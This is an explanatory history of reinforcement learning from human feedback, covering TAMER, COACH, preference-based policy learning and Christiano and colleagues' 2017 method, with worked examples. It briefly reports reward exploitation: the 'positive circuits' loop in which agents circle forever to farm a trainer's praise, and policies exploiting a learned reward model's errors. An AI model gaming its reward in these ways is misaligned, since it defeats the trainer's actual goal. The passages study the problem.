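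For the next piece, suppose that one placement would create a hole and another would raise the tallest column by a row. The model now predicts −0.2 for the hole and −0.1 for the extra height, so the player chooses the extra height. The trainer presses the "good" key. The error is 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1, and the weight on height rises to −0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 0.01. The trainer was probably pleased that the piece left no holes. But only the height changed, so only its weight is updated, and the model now predicts slight approval for building higher. Correcting this takes more key presses.

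The agent does not need to try actions at random. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad habit, the reward the agent predicts for it will eventually fall below the reward it predicts for some other action, and the agent will try that action instead.

### Feedback that arrives late

A Tetris piece takes more than a second to place, so the trainer's key press clearly refers to the last piece placed. In other tasks, the agent acts faster. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, it acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has already done something else by the time the trainer reacts.

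The 2009 version of TAMER divides the reward from each key press among recent steps according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay between a step and the trainer's response was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

| Time of the step, in seconds before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
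| 0 to 0.15 | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 37.5% |

The program mixes the features of these steps in the same proportions and then applies its usual update to the mixture.

Knox and Stone looked for evidence on these delays in a 1984 psychology study by William Hockley, in which he measured how quickly people pressed a button after searching a display for an item. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argued that watching an agent and judging its behaviour is a similar task, and proposed dividing up the credit using a curve shaped like Hockley's results.

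### Why the discount factor is zero

TAMER chooses the action that it predicts will earn the most reward from the trainer right now and ignores all later reward. In reinforcement learning terms, its discount factor γ is 0. This would work badly in a game of draughts where the only reward comes at the end, but a human trainer who knows the game can see where a careless move leads and will punish it at once. Knox and colleagues therefore treated the trainer's signal as a judgment of the move's long-term value, so the agent did not have to look ahead itself.

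Another reason is that people are generous with reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative, while the other had given equal amounts. An agent that looks far ahead can exploit this. Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor has to reach square 5, where the run ends, and the trainer gives 1 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left. With γ = 0, the robot compares 1 with −0.5 and walks to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the three-step walk from square 2 is worth 2.97, but stepping right and back again forever is worth about 25, so the robot never reaches the goal.

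Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem and showed that it happens in practice. They trained new agents on models of the feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers, using different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score. They then had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, teach a simulated robot frog to find water. The higher the discount factor, the less often the frog got there. The problem also explains why earlier designers chose unusually low discount factors, 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie, when 0.9 or more is normal for handwritten rewards.

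An agent that ignores future reward learns what to do in each situation but not what the trainer is trying to achieve. The trainer therefore has to supervise every detail, and the agent cannot work out another route when its usual one is blocked. Knox and Stone found that agents that considered future reward could learn from people if reaching the goal sent them back to the start instead of ending the run. These agents coped better when the maze changed.

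### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. Knox and Stone told the trainers which keys to press, but not how the program worked. They suggested that the trainers punish any pattern they disliked and reward the agent generously when it finally did something they wanted. The AI researchers also competed for a prize, a choice of Russian vodka or dinner.

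By the third game, the players cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned Tetris without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
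| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the others but soon stopped improving. Most trainers gave up after the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the agent any more. Knox and Stone suspected that the small, constant updates were limiting its performance. However, a decent policy learned in a few attempts may be more useful than a superb one learned in thousands when training a robot that wears out or a car that might crash.

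In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for it, four of them without a computer science background. They first drove the car themselves until they knew what a good run looked like. Knox and Stone compared their agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over the first 3 attempts and the other over the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for five attempts, after which the second caught up. The trainer's skill mattered a good deal, since agents with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the better Sarsa agent. The four non-specialists did as well as the rest or slightly better, but four people are too few to prove much.

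### COACH and Deep TAMER

TAMER's model works best if the trainer's opinion of an action stays fairly stable. Knox and colleagues doubted that it does. For example, someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on the wall may at first reward it for walking towards the wall, but soon expects more. The researchers therefore recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback.

Later researchers reconsidered what the feedback means. In "A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback" (2014), Robert Loftin, James MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted it as a message from a teacher with a particular teaching strategy, not as a numerical reward. In "Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" (2017), MacGlashan, Loftin, Michael Littman and others found in an experiment that whether people praise or punish an action depends on how the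 learner has been behaving. A teacher may praise an action while the learner is improving, but punish the same action once the learner has done better.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this finding into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They took human feedback to be an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average under its current policy:

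A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the value of following the policy from state s. Suppose that going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 4. If the agent picks each half the time, its average value, V(s), is 7, so going right has an advantage of 3. Once it goes right 95% of the time, V(s) is 9.7 and the advantage of going right shrinks to 0.3. A teacher whose feedback reflects the advantage will praise the agent less as it improves, and eventually hardly at all, which resembles what happened to Cobot.

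TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer's praise fades. A trainer might give 0.5 to a mediocre move early on, because it is an improvement, and later only 0.2 to a much better move that has become routine. TAMER treats these numbers as the values of the moves, so it may return to the mediocre one. COACH adjusts the policy after each signal, making the last action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment, in proportion to the signal's strength. Even weak praise therefore makes the better move more likely. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, a component called the critic estimates whether things went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the human trainer makes this judgement. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

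Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich, Vernon Lawhern and Stone extended TAMER in "Deep TAMER" (2018). The original relied on features chosen by a programmer, such as the holes in Tetris. Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network to predict the trainer's feedback from screen images, after another network has learned to compress them. It also stores past feedback so that it can learn from each piece of it many times. With about 15 minutes of feedback, it learned the Atari game Bowling well enough to outscore its trainers on average. Warnell and colleagues first released the paper in September 2017, three months after Christiano and colleagues released theirs, so Deep TAMER is related to modern RLHF but is not one of its origins.

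### What Knox and Stone drew on

Knox and Stone's 2008 paper cites no work on machine ethics. Of its 18 references, four are about programs that play Tetris, four about teaching agents through reward (Cobot, the two dogs and the kitchen), three about agents that take advice, two about learning from demonstrations, and four about reinforcement learning in general. The last is Mark Bouton's *Learning and Behavior*, a psychology textbook. The 18 references in the 2009 conference paper and the 31 in the 2014 article also include no work on machine ethics.

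This absence is more informative than the same absence from Russell's 1998 abstract, because machine ethics had held its 2005 symposium and published its early articles by the time TAMER appeared. *Moral Machines* came out too late for the first TAMER paper but not for the later ones.

Knox and Stone's description of the framework was also a natural place for a citation. They wrote, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." They meant only that the task itself contains no other standard. As a general claim, it would startle a machine ethicist, since trainers can be cruel or mistaken. Knox and Stone added that an agent serving a particular person may have to follow that person's preferences. They cited nobody on either point.

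Knox and Stone's stated aims were practical. Most people cannot program, and they wanted those people to be able to teach machines. They also wanted agents to learn from fewer attempts, because a self-driving car cannot practise by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (Knox, 2012), comes closer to the language of AI alignment when it calls for agents that can "understand what is wanted by their human users". But the thesis presents this as a matter of convenient communication, and its summary of the problem does not discuss whether users want the right things.

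TAMER drew explicitly on the study of animals. Knox and Stone took the word "shaping" from B. F. Skinner, who used it for training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Knox, Fasel and Stone cited a manual of animal training and thanked Michael Domjan, a psychologist at their university, for discussions of animal learning. They also used A. Daanje's 1951 study of the small movements that reveal what a bird is about to do. An owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake is punishing an intention revealed in a similar way, and Knox and colleagues wanted agents to learn from such warnings too.

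Machine ethicists had also turned to psychology, but Wallach's sources, Piaget and Kohlberg, studied how children come to reason about right and wrong. TAMER drew on animal training and reaction-time experiments, which covered when to give a reward but not what behavior deserves one. The two fields share an older source for the basic idea, Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposed educating a "child machine" partly through signals for reward and punishment. Allen, Smit and Wallach cited that paper in 2005, but Knox and Stone did not.

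Knox presented the design principles in March 2009 at an AAAI symposium in Palo Alto on agents that learn from human teachers. AAAI had also hosted the machine ethics symposium, more than three years earlier. The main funders of the TAMER work were the National Science Foundation and a machine learning programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Neither the shared host nor the funding is strong evidence that machine ethics influenced TAMER.

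Knox's education is a more interesting lead. According to a Lifeboat Foundation biography, he took his first degree in psychology, with a minor in philosophy, at Texas A&M. Allen and Varner were philosophers there when they wrote "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". Knox was in Austin by 2005, so he probably studied in College Station while at least one of them was teaching there. He could have heard about artificial moral agents years before he built TAMER. But he could equally have met neither of them, or have known Allen only for his writing on animal minds.

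Nothing in Knox's later career supports the first possibility. He went on to study the trainers themselves. *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) presented trainable agents as a new tool for experiments on human behaviour. He then joined Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT, where the kitchen experiments had taken place. A profile on Robohub, a robotics website, compares his research to animal training and says he tries his techniques on his dog. Another, by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his background as machine learning, human-computer interaction and models of human behaviour. The COACH team had a clearer tie to ethics, since MacGlashan and Littman had co-written a paper on ethical decision-making, but that paper appeared in 2016, eight years after TAMER.

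## Preference-based policy learning: robots ranked by an expert

Someone who trains a TAMER agent has to know whether each move was good, and a demonstrator for IRL has to perform the task. Both are difficult with a swarm, a large group of small, cheap robots that work together, because an engineer may know what the swarm should do without knowing what any single robot should do to bring it about. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag compared this to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony performs a given task, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). Nobody knows what to reward the ant for, and nobody can take its place to demonstrate the behaviour.

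Engineers often train robots in simulation first. Akrour and two colleagues at Université Paris-Sud saw two obstacles to doing this with swarms. The computation a simulation requires grows faster than the number of robots in it, and the robots differ slightly from one another when they leave the factory, so a policy that works for the simulated robot may not work for the real ones. The researchers wanted robots to learn by trying things out and showing the results to an expert, who would only have to say which of two attempts was better.

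### The training loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. The robot demonstrates a policy by running it for a fixed time.
2. The expert ranks this policy against the ones shown earlier.
3. A program fits a score to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot searches for policies that do well on this score, without the expert watching, and picks one to demonstrate next.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to the two halves of RLHF.

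To fit a score, the program needs a description of what the robot did. A small neural network with 121 adjustable numbers controlled the robot. Listing these numbers would describe a policy poorly, because a tiny change to one of them can make the robot turn left instead of right at the first obstacle and finish somewhere else. Abbeel and Ng had described driving by meaningful features, such as whether the car was touching another car. A robot with a few short-range sensors and no simulator cannot measure anything that informative, not even its distance from the target.

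Akrour and colleagues therefore used the sensor readings and motor commands that the robot already records at every time step. The first record becomes the first "sensorimotor state", and any later record that differs from all existing states by more than a set threshold becomes a new one. The description of a policy is the share of time the robot spends in each state. If it spends 80% of a run in state 1 and 20% in state 2, the description is (0.8, 0.2). Nobody has to say what the states mean, but the surroundings need some variety. In an empty room, the robot would have only one state, and all its policies would have the same description.

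### From rankings to a score

The score of a policy is a weighted sum of these shares,

J(μ) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

where μ₁ is the share of time in state 1 and w₁ is the weight of that state. It works like a reward function that pays w₁ for every time step in state 1, w₂ for every time step in state 2, and so on. The program looks for weights that

minimise ½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × (sum of all ξ)

subject to J(better) − J(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ for every ranked pair.

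Each pair has its own ξ (xi), which is zero or more and measures how far the pair falls short of a gap of 1. The constant C sets how heavily the program penalizes a shortfall. Without the first term, the program could produce any gap by making the weights enormous.

Suppose that in state 1 the robot has a wall in front of it, and in state 2 it has open floor. Run A has the description (0.8, 0.2) and run B has (0.2, 0.8). The expert prefers B. The gap between their scores is

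J(B) − J(A) = −0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂.

The smallest weights that make this gap equal to 1 are w ≈ (−0.83, 0.83). Run A then scores −0.5 and run B scores 0.5. The robot can now score runs the expert has never seen. For example, a run that spends 10% of its time at the wall scores about 0.67, so the robot ranks it above B.

This solution assumes that C is at least about 1.39. With C = 1, the setting that Akrour and colleagues used, the solution is (−0.6, 0.6), which has smaller weights but leaves a small shortfall. The order of the runs stays the same.

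The method comes from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that search engines use to order results. Akrour and colleagues used software by Thorsten Joachims, whose ranking method is a variant of the support vector machine. Abbeel and Ng had used the same kind of mathematics to separate an expert driver from other policies. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) pointed out that IRL and preference-based policy learning both learn weights for the features of a trajectory. In IRL, however, the expert's demonstration counts as better than everything the learner produces, while in preference-based policy learning the expert has to supply each comparison.

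A state that the robot has not yet visited has a weight of 0, so the score does not reward exploration. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for policies that differ from all earlier ones. To search for a new policy, the robot makes seven random variations of its current network, tries them out, keeps the best and repeats. In their maze experiment, it did this ten times between demonstrations, so it made about 70 runs that the expert did not have to watch for each one the expert judged.

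### A maze with a computed expert

Despite their objections to simulators, Akrour and colleagues tested the method in one so that others could reproduce the results. A simulated robot had to cross a maze using eight infrared sensors with a range of only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike to it. It reached the goal after demonstrating an average of 39 policies over 41 repetitions. When the search used the expert's preferences directly, without a learned score, it took 140 demonstrations. The score had weeded out unpromising policies before they reached the expert. This advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted the score to the numbers in the neural network instead of the time shares.

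In another test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned score cut the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The score did not help on a grid of sixteen squares, where a program that tried whatever was most different from its earlier attempts found the best route after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for preference-based policy learning.

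No person ranked the robot's runs in these experiments. In the maze, Akrour and colleagues used a rule that ranked a run higher if it came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and treated small differences as ties. In effect, they wrote an objective and hid it from the robot. This is a fair way to test whether comparisons contain enough information to learn from, but it doesn't show that people could give 39 consistent rankings of a robot that wanders for up to 2,000 time steps. Knox and Stone had used human trainers for TAMER two years earlier.

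### APRIL: choosing what to show next

Judging even 39 demonstrations is a lot of work for a person. The 2012 method, APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), reduces the number by choosing each demonstration more carefully. The expert also has an easier question to answer, whether the new run is better than the best one so far.

After a few rankings, many different sets of weights are still consistent with all of the expert's rankings. Some score a candidate run above the current best, and others score it below. APRIL chooses the candidate with the highest expected utility of selection, which is the higher of the candidate's score and the current best's under each set of weights, averaged over all the sets.

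| Run | Score under weights 1 | Under weights 2 | Under weights 3 | Plain average | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current best | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Cautious candidate | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Bold candidate | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The bold candidate is probably worse than the current best. If so, the expert will reject it and the robot loses only the time spent showing it. If the first set of weights is right, the robot has found something much better. The cautious candidate would teach the robot almost nothing.

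With hundreds of states, there are far too many sets of weights to average over, so APRIL solves the ranking program twice for each candidate, once as if the expert had preferred it and once as if the expert had rejected it. It then combines the two results, giving more influence to the one that fits more easily with the earlier rankings.

Akrour and colleagues took this criterion from Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier, who had developed it for online recommendation systems in 2010. They also drew on work by Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh, in which a user compares pictures until a graphics program finds a suitable way to render an image.

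They tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, again with rules in place of an expert. IRL started with a good demonstration, and APRIL caught up with it after about 15 comparisons in both tasks. In a later talk, Sebag said one demonstration was worth about 15 bits of feedback, but that the expert has to watch all the robot's attempts, which is boring if they are long.

### Teachers who make mistakes

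In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a 2013 workshop paper by the same three researchers, a real person finally did the judging. The learner was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to drive up to another robot. After each run, the person triggered the e-puck's front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, the back sensors if it was worse, and the side sensors if it was neither. In all five training sessions, the e-puck learned to reach the other robot after five judgments. But the person sometimes made mistakes. After one of them, the program gave its highest weight to the state in which the e-puck had nothing in sight, and the e-puck went astray for one round before it recovered. Akrour and colleagues concluded that they could not ignore such errors.

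With Jean-Christophe Souplet, they worked out how to allow for them in *Programming by Feedback* (2014). People find it hard to compare two runs that are almost equally good, or two that are both hopeless. Let z be the true difference in score between the runs. The model assumes that the user never errs if z is larger than some threshold δ (delta). Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer is ½ + z/(2δ), which falls to 50% as the difference vanishes. Nobody knows δ, and it may change from one judgment to the next, so the program averages over all values between 0 and a maximum M. The result is

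P(correct) = ½ + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)) for z between 0 and M.

With M = 1, this gives the following probabilities.

| True difference in score | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

After each answer, the program multiplies the plausibility of every set of weights by the probability that a user with those weights would have given that answer. A wrong answer on a close comparison lowers the plausibility of the true weights but does not rule them out. Letting δ vary also allows for users who change their minds, or for several users who take turns.

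Akrour and colleagues tested a simulated user on a grid of 25 squares, varying both how error-prone the user was and how error-prone the program assumed it to be. Surprisingly, the user made more mistakes when the program assumed it was less reliable than it was. The program gave the user's answers too little weight, so it learned slowly and kept showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. When the program assumed that a competent user was reliable, its demonstrations soon improved and the comparisons became easier. The simulated user's errors depended only on the runs it saw, so the experiment could not capture the annoyance or loss of interest that might also affect a human teacher.

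The method learned to balance a simulated bicycle after about 15 comparisons. A Nao humanoid robot learned simple movements, such as raising a hand, in 10 to 24 comparisons.

### Comparing actions instead of whole runs

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), by Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park, appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings as Akrour's first paper. The four researchers, who worked at the universities of Marburg and Darmstadt, were the second of the two groups that Kaufmann and colleagues place at the origin of modern RLHF. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz had edited a book on preference learning, the study of how programs can learn to rank things, and the group wanted to bring it into reinforcement learning.

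Cheng and colleagues illustrated the problem with numerical rewards using a 2009 study of cancer treatment by Yufan Zhao, Michael Kosorok and Donglin Zeng. To train a program to choose chemotherapy doses, Zhao and colleagues had to put numbers on tumour size, side effects and death. They gave a patient's death a reward of −60, which Cheng and colleagues called "a rather arbitrary number", and found that the choice of numbers strongly affected the results.

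Instead of using such numbers, they compared treatments directly. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both the worst side effects during treatment and the size of the tumour at the end. If one treatment shrinks the tumour more but the other is less toxic, the program leaves them unranked.

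To make such comparisons, the program simulates each possible action in a given state several times, with the current policy making all later decisions, and compares the outcomes. It then trains a separate model for each pair of actions to predict which is better in which states. It ranks the actions in a new state by combining the models' predictions as votes. An earlier method by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr learned from a state only if one action was clearly the best. If two of five actions are equally good and the other three are clearly worse, that method learns nothing from the state, while the pairwise method gets at least six comparisons. In Mountain Car and a pendulum-balancing task, Cheng and colleagues found that this advantage grew with the number of actions.

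In the cancer simulation, they trained the program on 1,000 virtual patients with four possible doses and tested it on 200 others. It balanced tumour size against side effects better than any mixture of fixed doses could. As in the Paris group's maze, the comparisons came from a simulator, and no human expert took part.

### Short clips and an imagined expert

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University thought that Akrour's expert had to watch too much. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they proposed showing the expert two short clips that start from the same situation. Most of their clips lasted 10 time steps. For a bicycle simulator with very short steps, they used 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. People also compared short clips in the 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences.

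Wilson and colleagues did not fit a score to the answers. They assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. If dᵢ is the average distance between clip i and what the ideal policy would have done, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ (sigma) measures how unreliable the expert is. If clip 1 is at a distance of 1, clip 2 at a distance of 2, and σ is 1, the expert prefers clip 1 about 84% of the time. The program keeps a large sample of policies that could be the ideal one and updates it after each answer.

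The researchers tried two ways of choosing clips. The first draws two policies from the sample and looks for a starting point from which they would behave very differently. The second generates many pairs of clips and picks the pair whose answer should change the program's beliefs most, which takes about ten times as much computation. In Mountain Car, the program did better with 50 questions chosen the second way than with 500 random ones. In the bicycle task, choosing clips carefully made little difference. The expert was again a program, this time with a policy the researchers had designed by hand.

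The Paris group replied in 2014 that short clips require the designer to know which situations are worth asking about. Wilson and colleagues had started their bicycle clips close to balance, because from most other positions the rider falls no matter which policy is used. Long runs need less preparation but are harder for the expert to judge.

Researchers still study learning from preferences between trajectories. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues present this approach as a more robust alternative to RLHF, because a policy trained on a learned reward model can exploit the model's errors.

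### What the researchers read

None of these papers cites any work on machine ethics. The 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues has 29 references, *APRIL* has 32, and the papers by Cheng and Wilson have 17 each. *Moral Machines* had been in print for two years when the first of these papers appeared, so the researchers could have found the field if they had looked.

The cancer example was the most obvious place for such a citation. How bad a patient's death is compared with severe side effects is an ethical question, and Cheng and colleagues recognised that a numerical answer would "always be subject to debate". They treated this as a measurement problem. Their solution still contains a moral judgment, that survival outranks everything else, but they did not discuss it as one. *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, the 2012 journal version by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, gives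 a similar motive, that numerical feedback is often unavailable or people make it up because the algorithm requires it.

The Paris group read work from outside engineering. *APRIL* credits the idea of using sensor and motor records to "A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness" (2001), by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. Since Akrour and colleagues cited a philosopher's work on perception, a dislike of philosophy is unlikely to explain why they cited no philosophical work on ethics.

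Akrour and colleagues also gave their own history of the method. Their poster for the 2014 paper divides programming into three ages. In the 1970s people wrote specifications, in the 1990s they gave examples, and in the 2010s they began to give feedback. In a 2015 lecture in French, *Programmation*, Sebag listed forerunners including a 1996 project to optimise the taste of coffee, along with the work on image rendering, recommendations and search. An earlier lecture, *Machine learning and the expert in the loop* (Sebag, 2014), began with Turing's 1950 paper, which machine ethicists had also cited.

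The authors' careers offer little more evidence of a link to machine ethics. Akrour's *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024) describes a doctorate with Sebag and Schoenauer, followed by posts in reinforcement learning, robotics and computer vision. The US Office of Naval Research funded Wilson's work, and the Navy also funded robot ethics, but a shared funder is very weak evidence of a link.

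### Alan Winfield and the Symbrion project

One of the 29 references in the 2011 paper has a machine ethicist as a co-author. It is a 2010 article on robots that forage as a swarm, by Wenguo Liu and Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England in Bristol. Winfield later became well known for building robots that follow simple ethical rules.

Akrour and Winfield were also connected through Symbrion, a European project that ran from 2008 to 2013. It funded Akrour, and Winfield worked on it as a swarm roboticist at UWE, one of the partners. The University of York's 2008 announcement, *York investigates evolving 'swarm' robots*, described robots that would join together into a single artificial organism and might one day rescue earthquake victims. According to the University of Graz, another partner, the docked robots would share energy and computing power. Winfield and Nicolas Bredeche,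 who had written the simulator that Akrour and colleagues used for the maze, both contributed to a 2013 conference paper that used Symbrion as its case study. Akrour and Winfield could easily have met.

Akrour and colleagues cite the foraging article as an example of swarm robotics, along with one article on flying robots and another on robots that avoid holes. The citation has nothing to do with ethics. Sebag used UWE's foraging robots in the same way in 2013, on an introductory slide that also showed Symbrion.

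The dates are a bigger obstacle. Winfield's first published machine ethics experiment seems to be *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), written with Christian Blum and Liu, the co-author of the foraging article. It cites *Moral Machines* but appeared three years after preference-based policy learning. When Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) looked for real robots with moral principles, they knew only of this work and the Andersons'. On his blog, Winfield (2014) explained that he and his colleagues had set out to test a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions and "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". This suggests that he had not spent years promoting machine ethics within Symbrion.

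Winfield was already interested in ethics, however. In September 2010 he attended a workshop of two British research councils that drew up principles for robotics. The principles cover the duties of people who design and use robots, and treat robots as tools, not moral agents. He might have talked about these ideas at a project meeting, but nothing in Akrour's papers reflects them.

Winfield's ethical robot also works differently. According to Robohub's *Ethical robots*, it simulates each action it could take next, rules out the unsafe ones, and can look for actions that reduce harm to people. Its designers decide in advance what counts as harm, and no expert ranks its behaviour. Akrour and colleagues had wanted to avoid simulation, and they let the expert decide what was good.

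### "A system of values"

The Paris group's own vocabulary seems more promising, because two of its phrases would fit easily into a paper on machine ethics or AI alignment. The conclusion of the 2011 paper describes the learned score as an embedded "system of values" that the robot can compute for itself. In September 2013, Sebag gave a talk in Reykjavik called *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*.

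By "system of values", Akrour and colleagues mean something narrower than the phrase suggests. Just after mentioning it, they suggest using it to adjust a robot's policy as its motors wear out. One of the slides from Reykjavik explains "values" as "state weights", the numbers w₁, w₂ and so on in the ranking program, and shows how they changed while the e-puck learned to approach the other robot. The teacher's values, in this sense, were the weights given to the sixteen positions the robot could be in relative to its target. Sebag and her colleagues gave much the same talk in Prague that month under a title that didn't mention values, *Interactive Robot Education*.

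The choice of word may still reflect how they saw the method. They thought of the score as belonging to a person, and the robot had to work out what that person wanted from imperfect evidence. Economists think of users in the same way, as do designers of recommendation systems, whom the group cited. The 2014 paper distinguishes a user whose judgments are consistent with one another from a competent user, whose judgments also fit the user's goal. It does not discuss whether the goal itself is good, which a machine ethicist would want to know.

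## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

By 2014, Akrour and colleagues could use a few comparisons to teach a humanoid robot to raise its hand. Meanwhile, other researchers were making rapid progress with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn useful features on their own. Such systems learned to play Atari games from screen images, and one beat a champion at Go. But they needed a score to maximise, and they trained for far longer than any person could watch. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train them on human comparisons instead.

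Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind released "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" in June 2017. They presented it that December at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They wanted a method that would work when a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The method also had to suit large problems and non-expert users, without taking up too much of their time.

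### Three processes running at once

The method has three parts, which run at the same time.

1. An agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible. The reward comes from a reward model, which is also a neural network.
2. The program picks two short clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one, calls it a tie or clicks "can't tell".
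3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

No part of the system has to wait for the others, so the agent can keep practising while the person compares two clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to judge a pair. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent that learned to do a backflip gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person judged 900 pairs in under an hour. Those pairs contain about 45 minutes of behaviour, so the person saw roughly 1% of what the agent did.

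Christiano and colleagues trained the agent using standard reinforcement learning algorithms with nearly standard settings. The main change was to encourage more exploration in the robot tasks, because the reward model keeps changing during training. An agent that settles on one behavior too early may miss what the model later learns to reward.

### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model predicts a reward for each step, but people judge whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip and assume that

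P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two sums. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so sums of 102 and 101 give the same answer.

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which its inventors meant for experiments in which people compare items two at a time. Christiano and colleagues also relate it to a rule for predicting choices from the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. On the common logistic Elo scale, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

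Training looks for the reward model that makes the person's answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

over all the answers. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and the other way round for clip 2. Both are ½ for a tie, and the program discards pairs that the person could not judge. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. A surprising answer also changes the model more. Choosing clip 1 pushes the two sums apart with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while choosing clip 2 pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73. TAMER's weights had also moved in proportion to the error in its prediction.

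A comparison between two clips doesn't identify which moment made one better. A person may prefer a clip in which a robot leaps forward and then stumbles, and the model may at first attribute part of that preference to the stumble. Correcting this takes more feedback, as it did with TAMER's Tetris player.

Akrour and colleagues had assumed in 2014 that a user never errs when one run is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, by assuming that there is always a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The probability in the example then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. This assumption hardly matters for a close pair, but it makes a large difference when someone gets an obvious one wrong.

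| Difference in summed reward | Probability of choosing the better clip | With the 10% allowance | Loss if the person picks the worse clip | With the 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

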